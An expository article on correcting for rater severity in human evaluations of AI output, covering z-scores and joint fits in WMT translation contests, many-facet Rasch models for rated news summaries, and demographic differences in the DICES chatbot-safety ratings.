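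*z* = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose a lenient rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and a harsh one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A 90 from the lenient rater and a 70 from the harsh one both become a *z* of 1. The contests ranked systems by their average *z*-score.

The organisers calculated each rater's mean from all of that person's scores, which in many years included scores for quality checks such as deliberately damaged translations. For some of the data, the software recorded which batch of up to 100 translations a score came from but not who gave it, so the organisers standardised each batch separately.

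Batches of separate sentences usually contained translations from every system in roughly equal proportions, because the organisers wanted a harsh or lenient rater to affect all systems equally. In 2019 WMT began to show raters whole documents so that they could judge each sentence in context, but it kept the same scoring formula. Documents often had more than ten sentences and contests often had ten or more systems, so many batches could no longer include every system. In the English–Lithuanian contest of 2019, the system online-A appeared in 44 batches, and only 17 of those also contained online-X.

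### What subtracting the mean removes

In the earlier example of three raters and thirty scores, system B was half a point better than system A, but its raw average was 0.70 points lower. Subtracting each rater's mean gives the following averages.

| Rater | Outputs from A | Average for A | Outputs from B | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −0.10 | 2 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.25 | 5 | +0.25 |
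| 3 | 2 | −0.40 | 8 | +0.10 |

B now correctly leads, and the gap within each rater's scores is still 0.50. But the fifteen scores for B average +0.19 and the fifteen for A average −0.19, a gap of only 0.38. Rater 3 scored mostly B's outputs, so B's quality raised that rater's mean, and subtracting the mean removed most of B's advantage from those scores, which make up more than half of B's total.

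Subtraction multiplies the true gap by the share of the variance in the system label that lies within raters. In that example the share is 5.7/7.5 = 0.76, so the true gap of 0.50 shrinks to 0.76 × 0.50 = 0.38.

If there are two systems and all raters see the same gap between them, subtracting each rater's mean score can shrink a lead but can't reverse it, whereas a reversal is possible with three systems. Suppose the true qualities are 5 for A, 4.5 for B and 2 for C. Rater 1 scores A and B, while rater 2, who is one point stricter, scores B and C. Each rater scores the same number of outputs from each of their two systems.

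| Rater | System | Average score | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5.0 | +0.25 |
| 1 | B | 4.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | B | 3.5 | +1.25 |
| 2 | C | 1.0 | −1.25 |

B's average is now +0.50 and A's is +0.25, so the second-best system wins. Subtraction has removed rater 2's extra strictness, but it has also raised B's score because B appeared beside a very poor system, C. The quality of C should not affect whether A ranks above B, but here it does. If C's quality were 4 instead of 2, B's average would be 0 and A would win.

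Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't reliably fix this. Rater 2 saw a wider range of quality, so the division shrinks B's bonus. If all outputs from the same system were equally good, the full *z*-scores would be +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The order would be right, but the two gaps would be equal, when the true gaps are 0.5 and 2.5. Real outputs vary much more, and if a rater's scores for one system's outputs have a standard deviation of 2 points, B leads again, by 0.20 to 0.12.

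### Fitting raters and systems together

The alternative is to estimate the raters' severities and the systems' qualities at the same time, in a regression with a term for each rater and each system:

score = system quality + rater severity + noise

In the example with three systems, the fit works as follows.

1. Both raters scored B, and rater 2 gave it 3.5 where rater 1 gave 4.5. Rater 2 is therefore one point stricter.
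2. Adding that point back to rater 2's scores gives 4.5 for B and 2 for C.
3. Rater 1's scores give 5 for A and 4.5 for B, so the order is A, B, C, with the correct gaps.

When the scores are noisy, the regression finds the values that fit all the ratings together best. It gives the within effect of 0.50 for the three raters and two systems.

The fit depends on B, the one system that both raters scored. If rater 2 had scored C and a fourth system D instead, the data would show how A compares with B and how C compares with D, but not how A compares with C. The model would predict the same scores if rater 2 were one point stricter and C and D were each one point better. Knowles makes the same point about standardising the scores of raters who have judged different sentences.

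A chain of shared systems is enough to link the raters, but estimates become less precise as the chain gets longer. Suppose one rater scores systems A and B, another scores B and C, and each scores *n* outputs per system with noise variance *σ*². The estimated difference between A and C then has error variance 4*σ*²/*n*, twice what it would be if one rater had scored both. A rater's particular liking for B would also distort the estimate.

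Software doesn't always warn about missing links between raters. A model with a random intercept for each rater will still return a difference between A and C, because it assumes that the raters on both sides come from the same distribution of severities. That assumption is reasonable with many randomly assigned raters on each side, but with only one rater per side, the estimate is just the difference between the raw averages. Rasch models, which express severity and quality on a log-odds scale, also need linked raters.

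### How stable the rankings were

Knowles tested whether standardisation made WMT's results depend on which other systems took part. Removing a system should shift the other systems' *z*-scores, but if standardisation corrects only for differences between raters, those systems should keep their order. Knowles recalculated 46 rankings from 2018 to 2020, each for one language pair in one year, without certain systems. The table shows in how many rankings the remaining systems changed order.

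| Removed from the data | Separate sentences (21 rankings) | Whole documents (25 rankings) |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 | 18 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 | 18 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 | 17 |

Many of these changes were swaps between systems with nearly equal scores. WMT also grouped systems into clusters separated by statistically significant differences, and the clusters were more stable. Removing the human translations still changed the clusters in 12 of the 25 document rankings and one of the 21 sentence rankings.

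Removing a system also leaves fewer ratings, which could itself cause instability. Knowles therefore ran a second test that kept all the ratings but divided the scores for human translations by a number between 1.25 and 10, as if a weaker competitor had taken their place. In the English–German contest of 2020, this was enough to produce every possible result for two systems, AFRL and PROMT_NMT:

- With the original scores, AFRL was ahead, but not significantly.
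- With the human scores divided by 1.25 or 1.5, AFRL was significantly better.
- With the human scores divided by 2, PROMT_NMT was significantly better.
- With the human scores divided by 4 or 10, PROMT_NMT was ahead, but not significantly.

No score for either system had changed. That contest was unusual because it included several human translations, but the Chinese–English contest of the same year, with about 2,000 ratings per system, had a similar problem. Its published ranking put VolcTrans significantly ahead of every other system, and this lead disappeared as the human scores fell.

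These tests show that the rankings depended on the competing systems, but not which version of a ranking was right. A joint fit wouldn't pass all of the tests perfectly either, because removing a system also removes information about the raters. But with a joint fit, unlike with standardising, shifting all of one system's scores by a constant changes that system's estimate without changing the differences between the others.

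Both formats used the same formula, so the contrast between them is the most informative result. A batch of 70 sentences taken from ten-sentence documents contains only seven translated documents, so its mean depends heavily on which systems produced them. The documents also differed in difficulty, and the raters did not judge every system on the same ones, so the batch means contain error that no correction for rater severity can remove.

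Knowles suggested scoring all systems on the same documents and giving every rater a common set of translations to score. The common set would show how severe each rater is relative to the others. Knowles cautioned that raters might behave differently on the common set than on the rest of their work if the two differ in their range of quality.

### Which assignments give rankings that replicate

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Parker Riley and colleagues at Google tested the designs that Knowles proposed by simulating many repetitions of an evaluation. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translations from the 2022 contest, covering 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems on 181 documents. Professional translators, seven for German and six for Chinese, marked errors as minor or major, and a formula turned the errors into a score. Three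 raters assessed every system's translation of each document, so the researchers could draw subsets of the ratings to imitate smaller studies with different designs.

The *stable ranking probability* measures how often a study's results replicate. It is the share of pairs of studies with the same design in which every significant difference in one study has the same direction in the other.

Three ways of assigning translations to raters gave very different results:

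- **No constraint.** A rater could receive more translations from some systems than from others. This was the least stable design.
- **Equal numbers from every system, possibly on different documents.** This was much more stable, because severity cancels.
- **Every system's translation of a document to the same rater.** This was generally the most stable, and for German it roughly doubled the probability compared with no constraint.

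The last design also cancels the rater-by-item interaction, such as one rater's strictness about legal prose. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend it, and it only requires the evaluator to assign raters documents instead of single translations.

They also compared four treatments of the scores: leaving them unchanged, converting them to *z*-scores, multiplying each rater's scores by a constant so that all raters had the same mean, and adjusting that constant to give more weight to raters who found more errors. The *z*-score was the most stable even when each rater had seen every system's version of a document, though the improvement was sometimes small. Subtracting the rater's mean can't explain this improvement, because it shifts every system's average equally when the rater scores the same number of outputs from each, so the gain must come from dividing by the rater's standard deviation.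 Harsh raters' scores are more spread out, so without this rescaling they influence the ranking more than lenient raters do.

Standardising helped more when raters were poorly assigned to translations. When the assignment was unconstrained, standardising made the Chinese studies about as stable as those in which one rater saw all the translations of a document. Riley and colleagues recommend *z*-scores only weakly, because the largest gains came in designs they advise against.

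Sharing the work equally among raters made the German rankings more stable but the Chinese rankings less stable. Pairs of Chinese raters agreed more closely on the overall order of the systems (a rank correlation of 0.85, against 0.69 for German) but less on single documents (0.29 against 0.40). When one person rated most of a set, the document-level disagreements averaged out, and the ranking depended little on who that person was. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with training to reduce disagreement. They also found that, for a fixed number of ratings, it was better to collect one rating per translation than to collect two per translation on half as many documents.

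All the simulated studies drew on the same six or seven raters. A design can therefore score well by reproducing those raters' shared preferences, though new raters might rank the systems differently. Riley and colleagues add that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one. Standardising can have this effect, since it would put B first every time if raters were always assigned as in the example with A, B and C.

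### When standardising is good enough

Standardising needs only each rater's mean and standard deviation, and an evaluator can do it in a spreadsheet after collecting the ratings. It also adjusts for differences in how much of the scale raters use, which a joint fit with one severity term per rater does not.

Subtracting each rater's mean adds little bias when every rater sees a similar mix of systems. If a rater scores *m* outputs picked at random from all the systems, this multiplies the expected differences between systems by 1 − 1/*m*. With 100 outputs, every expected difference shrinks by 1%, so the subtraction doesn't favour any system. The original sentence batches came close to this kind of random mix. In the three-rater example the mixes were very uneven, but subtraction still gave a lead of 0.38, which is much closer to the truth than the deficit of 0.70 without it.

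Researchers still standardise scores by rater. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) used each worker's mean and standard deviation, and found that two systems, LT22 and JDExploreAcademy, would have ranked higher on raw scores in the text-only evaluation. A difference like this is a reason to check who rated those systems. They may have had lenient raters, in which case the standardised ranking is better, or they may have been rated alongside strong competitors, in which case the raw ranking may be better. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), in which professional raters saw two translations side by side, also used *z*-scores, citing Riley and colleagues.

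### What WMT does now

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 systems researchers entered in the 2025 contest used large language models. The organisers added 24 more, including general-purpose language models and online translation services. For most languages, raters marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100, a method called *error span annotation*. The official result was a plain average of these scores, without standardisation by rater.

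With a plain average, small imbalances in who rated what can change the ranking, because the leading systems are now so close. In English–Italian, the top four averaged between 78.7 and 79.4. If one rater were 10 points harsher than another, a system that received 57% of its scores from the harsher rater, instead of half, would lose 0.7 points, which is the gap between first and fourth place.

Each rater's batch contained translations from several systems, which limits such imbalances. The organisers also had every rater for a language complete the same control batch, much as Knowles had suggested. This shared batch links all the raters, so anyone reanalysing the data can estimate rater and system effects together. Kocmi and colleagues say that the control batches make it possible to model rater bias, but the official averages don't correct for it.

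The control batches also show that severity is only part of the problem. The average correlation between two raters' scores on these batches was 0.28 for English–Japanese (40 raters) and 0.23 for English–Chinese (39 raters). Standardising would leave these correlations unchanged, because they reflect noise and disagreement about the translations themselves. A single person rated all the Czech–German translations, so differences in severity between raters can't bias that ranking, but there are no other raters' scores to show whether anyone else would agree with it.

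For 2026, WMT (2026) announced *contrastive* evaluation, in which a rater sees several systems' translations of the same document together. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the organisers' report on the contest, subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this format with professional translators, who scored English-to-Japanese translations from nine systems and a human translation. Showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points out of 100. The ranking's stability hardly changed (0.802 with one translation and 0.813 with three), as measured by how well subsets of the data reproduced the full order.

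Zouhar and colleagues argue that contrastive scores need no statistical correction. This is reasonable in their experiment, largely because each rater saw every system's translation of a document, spread over several screens, the design Riley and colleagues recommend. Showing translations side by side doesn't by itself balance rater severity across systems if raters see different subsets of the systems.

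Side-by-side presentation also brings back a mild form of the problem with relative ranking. A translation scored about 0.5 points lower, on average, when a stronger one was on the screen. Zouhar and colleagues consider this effect negligible because it is smaller than the differences between systems and because they chose the translations on each screen at random. But some of those differences are about as small. With three translations per screen, Gemini-2.5-Pro led Algharb by 0.6 points.

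Random selection would even out the effect, but WMT planned to use *dynamic sampling* in 2026, which adjusts how much each system is rated so that people can evaluate every entry. If such a scheme concentrates on the leading systems, they will more often share a screen with strong competitors, and raters who join late will see a better mix of systems than early raters do. Subtracting each rater's mean would then lower the leaders' scores because they were rated alongside other strong systems, as it lowered A's score for sharing a rater with B. A plain average would leave the late raters' severity in the scores. A joint fit would correct for differences in severity, because every screen links the systems on it through the same rater, but it would need an extra term for the quality of the other translations on the screen.

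## Rated summaries: estimating each rater's severity

WMT's organisers adjusted for severity by rescaling each rater's scores. Researchers in educational testing more often estimate the raters' severities and the quality of the work in a single model. In February 2026, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied such a model to ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had released. Two systems that had trailed on raw scores moved to the top. Severity is unlikely to explain the change, because most raters scored every system's summary of each article they read.

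### How OpenAI collected the ratings

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained systems on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They then tested whether the systems could also summarise news articles.

The researchers hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, trained them, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. In the main task, agreement meant preferring the same one of two summaries. This check doesn't screen out severe raters, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can prefer the same summary.

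The systems' news summaries differed too much in length to compare directly, so raters scored each one from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Rubrics described what deserved a 1, a 4 and a 7. For example, a summary that left out at least one important piece of information was supposed to get a 4 for coverage.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed 6,312 ratings by 15 raters of summaries from 19 systems, counting human writers and the first three sentences of each article as systems. Rating all 19 summaries for each of the 639 articles they report would take at least 12,141 ratings, so many articles can't have had all 19 rated. Only 371 summaries had scores from at least two raters. If a "rating" is one rater's set of four scores, more than 90% of the rated summaries had only one rater.

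When two raters scored the same summary, they agreed moderately at best. Quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement coefficient that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to scores clustering at 7. Two raters gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time, but much of that agreement would happen by chance when nearly everyone gives 7s.

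### The many-facet Rasch model

In the original Rasch model, the chance that a pupil answers a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. The *many-facet Rasch model* adds other influences, such as the severity of a rater. For a single criterion it is

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = quality − severity − *τ*ₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability that this rater gives this summary a score of *k*, and *τ*ₖ is the threshold between *k* − 1 and *k*. Each threshold separates two neighbouring scores, whereas a threshold in a cumulative logit model separates all the scores below it from all those above. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also subtract a difficulty for each criterion, because raters may give a 7 more readily for coherence than for coverage.

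Suppose the six thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and a summary has a quality of 1. For a severe rater (severity +1), the log-odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so a 5 is 0.6 times as likely as a 4. For a lenient rater (severity −1), the log-odds are 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so a 5 is 4.5 times as likely as a 4. Repeating this for every pair of neighbouring scores gives all seven probabilities. The severe rater's expected score is 4.0 and the lenient rater's is 5.9.

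### Correcting one summary's score

Suppose the severe rater gives a summary a 4, the lenient rater gives it a 6, and the evaluator already knows how severe each rater is.

1. The model looks for the quality at which the two expected scores add up to the observed total of 10. At a quality of 1 they add up to 9.87, which is slightly too low.
2. At a quality of 1.07 they add up to 10, so this is the estimate.
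3. The corrected score, or *fair average*, is what a rater of average severity would be expected to give a summary of that quality. Here it is 5.06.

The raw average was 5, so correcting for severity barely changes the score when a severe and a lenient rater balance each other, but it changes the score much more when only one of them rated the summary.

| Scored by | Raw average | Estimated quality | Corrected score |
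|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rater only | 4 | 1.00 | 4.99 |
| Lenient rater only | 6 | 1.17 | 5.15 |
| Both | 5 | 1.07 | 5.06 |

Correcting for rater severity can change decisions. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, analyses essays from a test of German as a foreign language. One examinee's raw average of 4.33 rounded to the second-highest level, but the corrected, or "fair", average of 4.84 would have earned the highest.

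The method has trouble with perfect scores. If the lenient rater had given a 7 and nobody else had scored the summary, no finite quality would match that score, because the expected score always stays below 7. The analyst then needs a prior or some other adjustment, which partly determines the corrected score. OpenAI's raters gave so many 7s that this probably affected many summaries.

### Centrality and erratic raters

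Some raters overuse the middle of the scale, a habit called *centrality*. They give a 6 or 7 only to very good summaries and a 1 or 2 only to very bad ones, so their thresholds lie far apart. For example, a rater of average severity might have thresholds twice as far from zero as those above, running from −5 to 5. A summary with a quality of 2 gets an expected score of 5.0 from this rater, compared with 5.9 from a rater of the same severity with the original thresholds. A summary with a quality of −2 gets 3.0 from the first rater and 2.1 from the second.

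Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimate separate thresholds for each rater and measure centrality by the standard deviation of those thresholds. Their analysis correctly treats a large standard deviation as a sign of centrality, although one sentence in the paper associates centrality with closely spaced thresholds. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, use a model with fewer parameters, in which all raters share one set of thresholds and each rater has a single number that stretches or compresses it. For the central rater above, that number would be 2. In their two sets of essay ratings, allowing for centrality changed the rank order of examinees.

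Other raters are erratic, giving high scores where the model expects low ones and the reverse. Two *fit statistics* help to find them. For each score, the analyst calculates

*z*² = (score − expected score)² / variance of the score under the model

*Outfit* is the average of *z*² over all of a rater's scores. *Infit* weights each *z*² by the variance, which makes it less sensitive to a few very unexpected scores. Both should be close to 1. If a rater's twentieth score is 2 when the model's expected score is 5 and the variance is 1, its *z*² is 9. If *z*² is 1 for each of the other nineteen scores, the outfit is (19 + 9)/20 = 1.4. Analysts commonly accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, though stricter ones use about 0.7 to 1.3.

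Infit values well below 1 mean that a rater's scores are more predictable than they should be. Jin and Eckes (2022) found low infit unsuitable for detecting centrality in both simulated and real ratings, although analysts have often used it for that purpose.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give no fit statistics for individual raters. They suggest flagging raters in the top and bottom 2.5% on each measure for retraining. This rule flags the same share of raters however good or bad the pool is, so a fixed limit would be more informative.

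### How far the severities spread

The paper plots the raters' severities but doesn't give numerical values. Most were near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also had widely spaced thresholds for many of the systems, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish single out this rater for closer examination.

The severities of the 18 trained raters of the German essays spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range of the examinees' proficiency. On a four-level scale numbered 2 to 5, the most severe rater would give an average essay 3.00 and the most lenient would give it 4.23. Despite these differences, each rater was consistent in their own scoring, with infit values between 0.75 and 1.39.

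### Why the ranking changed

By raw score, T5, a Google system trained on news summaries, ranked first among the trained systems. An OpenAI system trained on the same kind of data came second, and the larger of the two main systems trained on human feedback came third. In the many-facet model, both feedback systems ranked above T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent the systems, since some look strong only because lenient raters scored them.

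Differences in rater severity are unlikely to explain why T5 scored higher than the feedback systems. OpenAI had the same rater score all 19 summaries of an article, so a harsh rater would lower every system's score on that article by the same amount. The gaps were also large. For overall quality, Stiennon and colleagues report averages of 5.92 for T5, 5.25 for the larger feedback system and 4.86 for the smaller one. Even if half the raters scored two points lower than the rest, severity alone would produce the 0.67-point gap between T5 and the larger feedback system only if the share of scores from harsh raters were 33 percentage points higher for the feedback system.

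Part of the change must have another cause, because the larger feedback system also rose from third to second when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a simpler Rasch model with no rater terms.

More likely, they fitted a separate model for each system. Adding 1 to every summary's quality and every rater's severity leaves all the predictions unchanged, so each model needs a rule that fixes its zero point. The paper doesn't state its rule, but a common one, which Eckes used, sets the average severity to zero. If two lenient raters had scored only system A and two severe raters only system B, separate models would estimate both pairs' severity as average, and A would keep its unfair advantage. Separate models therefore can't correct the problem that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe.

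Logits from separate models may not be comparable in size either. In the example, a score of 5 corresponds to a quality of about 1 with the ordinary thresholds and 2 with the central rater's. A system whose model has more widely spaced thresholds can therefore get a higher estimate from the same scores, if those scores are above the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the raters of the larger feedback system scored severely and centrally, so wider spacing could have contributed to that system's rise. Converting every estimate back to the 1–7 scale with one common set of thresholds would show how much it contributed.

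The separate models also had little data. Each system had only about 20 summaries scored by two raters, too few to compare the severity of 15 raters well. The other summaries are more useful for this comparison if the analyst assumes that all raters received summaries of similar average quality. Each rater gave each system about 89 scores on average across all four criteria. The Council of Europe guide recommends, as a rule of thumb, at least ten observations of each score, but most of these raters seldom used the lower scores.

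Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the systems in one model but couldn't estimate it. This may be because each summary comes from only one system, so raising a system's term by 1 and lowering the quality of all its summaries by 1 would leave the predicted ratings unchanged. Leaving out the system term would solve this. The analyst could fit all the summaries together, with one severity per rater, and then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries.

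The paper gives no margins of error for the ranks and doesn't test the corrected scores on new ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. The 371 summaries with more than one rater could be used to test whether the first rater's corrected score predicts the second rater's score better than the raw score does. Until someone fits a joint model, the raw ranking is the safer guide to which summaries these 15 people preferred.

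### Fixed severities and random intercepts

The standard many-facet model treats each rater's severity as a fixed effect, without specifying a distribution of severities across raters, so it does not partially pool the severity estimates as a random-intercept model does.

Partial pooling and a fixed-effect model give nearly the same severity estimates when each rater has given many scores. The most severe rater of the German essays had an estimated severity of 2.40, with a standard error of 0.30, from 60 scores. The severities had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so partial pooling would reduce the estimate only to 2.30. If the same estimate came from six scores, its standard error would be about 0.95 and partial pooling would reduce it to 1.67. A fixed-effect model would still correct for the full 2.40, much of which could be chance. However, partial pooling can correct a rater's scores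 too little if that rater really is extremely harsh and most of the others are alike.

An analyst can combine the two approaches by fitting a Bayesian Rasch model like Eckes and Jin's, which can pool severities through its priors. Logit-scale and linear models still differ in how severity affects scores. A linear model with a random intercept shifts all of a rater's scores by the same number of points. In the Rasch model, the example's severe and lenient raters differ by 2.0 points on a summary with a quality of 0, but by only 1.5 points at a quality of 2, because the lenient rater's score is approaching the top of the scale. This narrowing is more realistic when many scores are close to the maximum.

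### When severity depends on the output

In their basic form, both models give each rater a single severity for all summaries. Suppose a rater is one logit harsher than other raters on summaries from feedback systems and one logit more lenient on human-written ones. If the rater scores equal numbers of each, the estimated severity is about zero and the correction changes almost nothing. If the rater scores only summaries from feedback systems, the estimated severity includes the rater's dislike of them, and the correction removes it. A random slope, or an interaction term in a Rasch model, can separate dislike from severity if the rater and others have scored enough summaries of both kinds.

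Such patterns are common among human raters. For the German essays, 18.5% of the 54 rater-criterion combinations had an interaction at least twice its standard error, compared with 3.9% of the rater-examinee combinations. Most raters were about equally strict with different examinees, but some were stricter on one criterion than on another. Eckes found much the same in an earlier analysis, *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*.

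When language models do the rating, their severity can also vary with the question and the group targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models answer ten questions about hateful comments. A model's severity differed significantly from its usual level in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, and in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and targeted group. Four of the nine were also significantly less likely to call comments hateful when the questions came in reverse order.

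### Whether there is one true quality

The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality value, so it treats any disagreement left after correcting for severity as noise. People who see disagreement as information object that a single corrected score hides useful information. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered more of the post but wrongly reported doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but missed the main point. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. They weighed accuracy and coverage differently, and adjusting for severity can't determine which choice was right.

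Measurement theorists reply that their model doesn't require raters to give the same scores. The Council of Europe guide quotes Tim McNamara, who thought that training should make each rater self-consistent, and that testers should "accept variability in stable rater characteristics as a fact of life" and compensate for it. Agreement also doesn't prove that scores are accurate. The two most severe raters of the German essays gave the same mark to 60% of the essays they both rated, one of the highest rates of any pair, yet both gave much lower marks than the average rater.

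On this view, a corrected score predicts what the average rater in the pool would give, which is useful even if no true quality exists. The score depends on who is in the pool, so if all the raters are harsh, the corrected scores will be harsh too.

The reply is convincing for severity but less so for taste, because when tastes differ, the average rater's score may match nobody's opinion. Fit statistics can reveal these conflicts when several people rate the same outputs. When only one person rates an output, that person's taste becomes part of the estimated quality.

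Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked whether the four criteria measure roughly the same thing, and found an average internal consistency of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. A rater who rates a summary highly on one criterion therefore tends to rate it highly on the others. This statistic doesn't measure whether a different rater would agree, which would require a second rater for many more of the summaries.

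## Chatbot safety rated by 123 people

Correcting scores for severity treats a rater's harshness as error. That correction is harder to justify when people judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, because the harsh rater may be someone the reply would hurt. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings collected from an unusually large and varied panel to study such differences.

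### 350 conversations and 16 questions

DICES-350, part of the dataset, contains 350 conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 raters lived in the United States, and each answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. Raters also reported their gender, age group, and race or ethnicity.

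Aroyo and colleagues combined each rater's 16 answers about a conversation into one overall rating. The rating is unsafe if the rater saw a problem on any question, unsure if the rater saw none but was unsure about at least one, and safe otherwise. This rule magnifies differences in how strict raters are. If the answers were independent, a rater who saw a problem on 2.5% of the questions would end up rating 33% of the conversations unsafe, and a rater who saw one on 5% would end up rating 56% unsafe.

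Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 gave 36,400 overall ratings, just over 60% of them "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that the screening also flagged raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, though someone inspected their answers before removing these raters. Such screening can discard sincere minority opinions along with careless work, so the remaining ratings may understate how much people disagree.

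### What the design can separate

DICES-350 has a crossed design, meaning that every rater rated every conversation. One conversation therefore can't look worse than another because it was assigned harsher raters. Differences between groups of raters also can't come from which conversations they saw, so if Black raters call more conversations unsafe than White raters do, the reason can't be that they were shown worse ones.

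The design also shows whether groups disagree about a particular conversation. In one, a person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the person returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. With groups this small, the gap of 34 percentage points has a standard error of about 14 points. A few of the 350 conversations would probably show gaps this large by chance, but the history of lynching makes a real difference plausible here.

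Comparing demographic groups, however, always means comparing different people. The 350 ratings from each person are enough to measure individual severity well, but any estimate for Black raters as a group still comes from only 23 people.

### A model of race, gender and age

*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) fitted Bayesian multilevel models to all of DICES, which has 101,286 ratings from 252 people on 1,340 conversations. DICES-350 is the third phase of that dataset. Raters in the United States and India judged the other 990 conversations in the two earlier phases.

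Their main model is a *cumulative probit*. It works like the cumulative logit model in the health-message study, but the noise has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The predictor is

*η* = race × (gender + age + phase) + education + rater + conversation

The multiplication sign means the model includes each predictor and its combinations with race, so the gap between women and men, for example, can differ between racial groups. The rater and conversation terms are random intercepts. A rating is unsafe if *η* plus noise exceeds 1.36, and safe if the sum falls below 1.11.

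The coefficients are easier to understand as percentages. For a college-educated White man of average age in phase 3, the fixed part of *η* is 0.35. Raters, conversations and noise add a variance of about 0.65 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.4, or a standard deviation of 1.55. The expected share of unsafe ratings is therefore 26%, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds (1.36 − 0.35)/1.55 = 0.65. The same calculation for other groups gives the following shares for DICES-350.

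| Raters | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 26% | 30% |
| Black | 33% | 32% |
| Latine | 33% | 35% |
| East Asian | 40% | 26% |

East Asian women flagged fewer conversations than East Asian men, while White women flagged slightly more than White men. This contrast is the clearest combined effect of race and gender, with a coefficient of −0.78 (95% interval −1.46 to −0.13). The corresponding coefficient for South Asian women is +0.50, but its interval (−0.07 to 1.08) includes zero.

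Younger raters called more conversations unsafe, although the paper states the opposite in one sentence. The age coefficient of −0.43 applies to White raters, the model's reference group. It implies that White men in the youngest group flagged about 34% of the DICES-350 conversations and those in the oldest about 21%. The estimated age difference is less than half as large for Black and East Asian raters, though those estimates are imprecise.

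Some of the largest estimates rest on very few people. South Asian raters appear much more likely than White raters to call phase 3 conversations unsafe, relative to phase 1. But all phase 3 raters lived in the United States, and according to Homan and colleagues only five South Asian raters did. The comparison between phases therefore reflects a change in the raters' country as well as in the conversations. In a separate model that included experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was, the ten Indigenous raters responded most strongly to harm. Their predicted share of unsafe ratings rose 33 points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with 11 points for White raters.

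### Most of the variance lies within groups

The earlier version of the paper lists a rater standard deviation of 2.329 for a model without demographics and 2.246 for the model with race, gender, age and education. These figures appear in a table of odds ratios and are probably exponentiated, so the actual standard deviations would be 0.85 and 0.81. If they are exponentiated, raters and conversations together account for 60% of the variance in the model without demographics, close to the 59% that Homan and colleagues report. This reading also fits the raw ratings, since Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, found that White men in DICES-350 chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

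The rater variance falls from 0.71 to 0.65 when the model includes demographics, so about 92% of it remains. This comparison is rough, because 44 raters did not report their race and the two models probably used different numbers of ratings. As another check, the differences between the eight groups in the table of percentages correspond to a variance of about 0.03 in *η*, compared with 0.65 among raters within a group. By this estimate, race and gender explain around 5% of the differences in severity.

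Two White men can differ from each other more than any two groups in the table do. A White man whose severity is one standard deviation above his group's average would call about 44% of the conversations unsafe, while one whose severity is one standard deviation below it would call about 8% unsafe.

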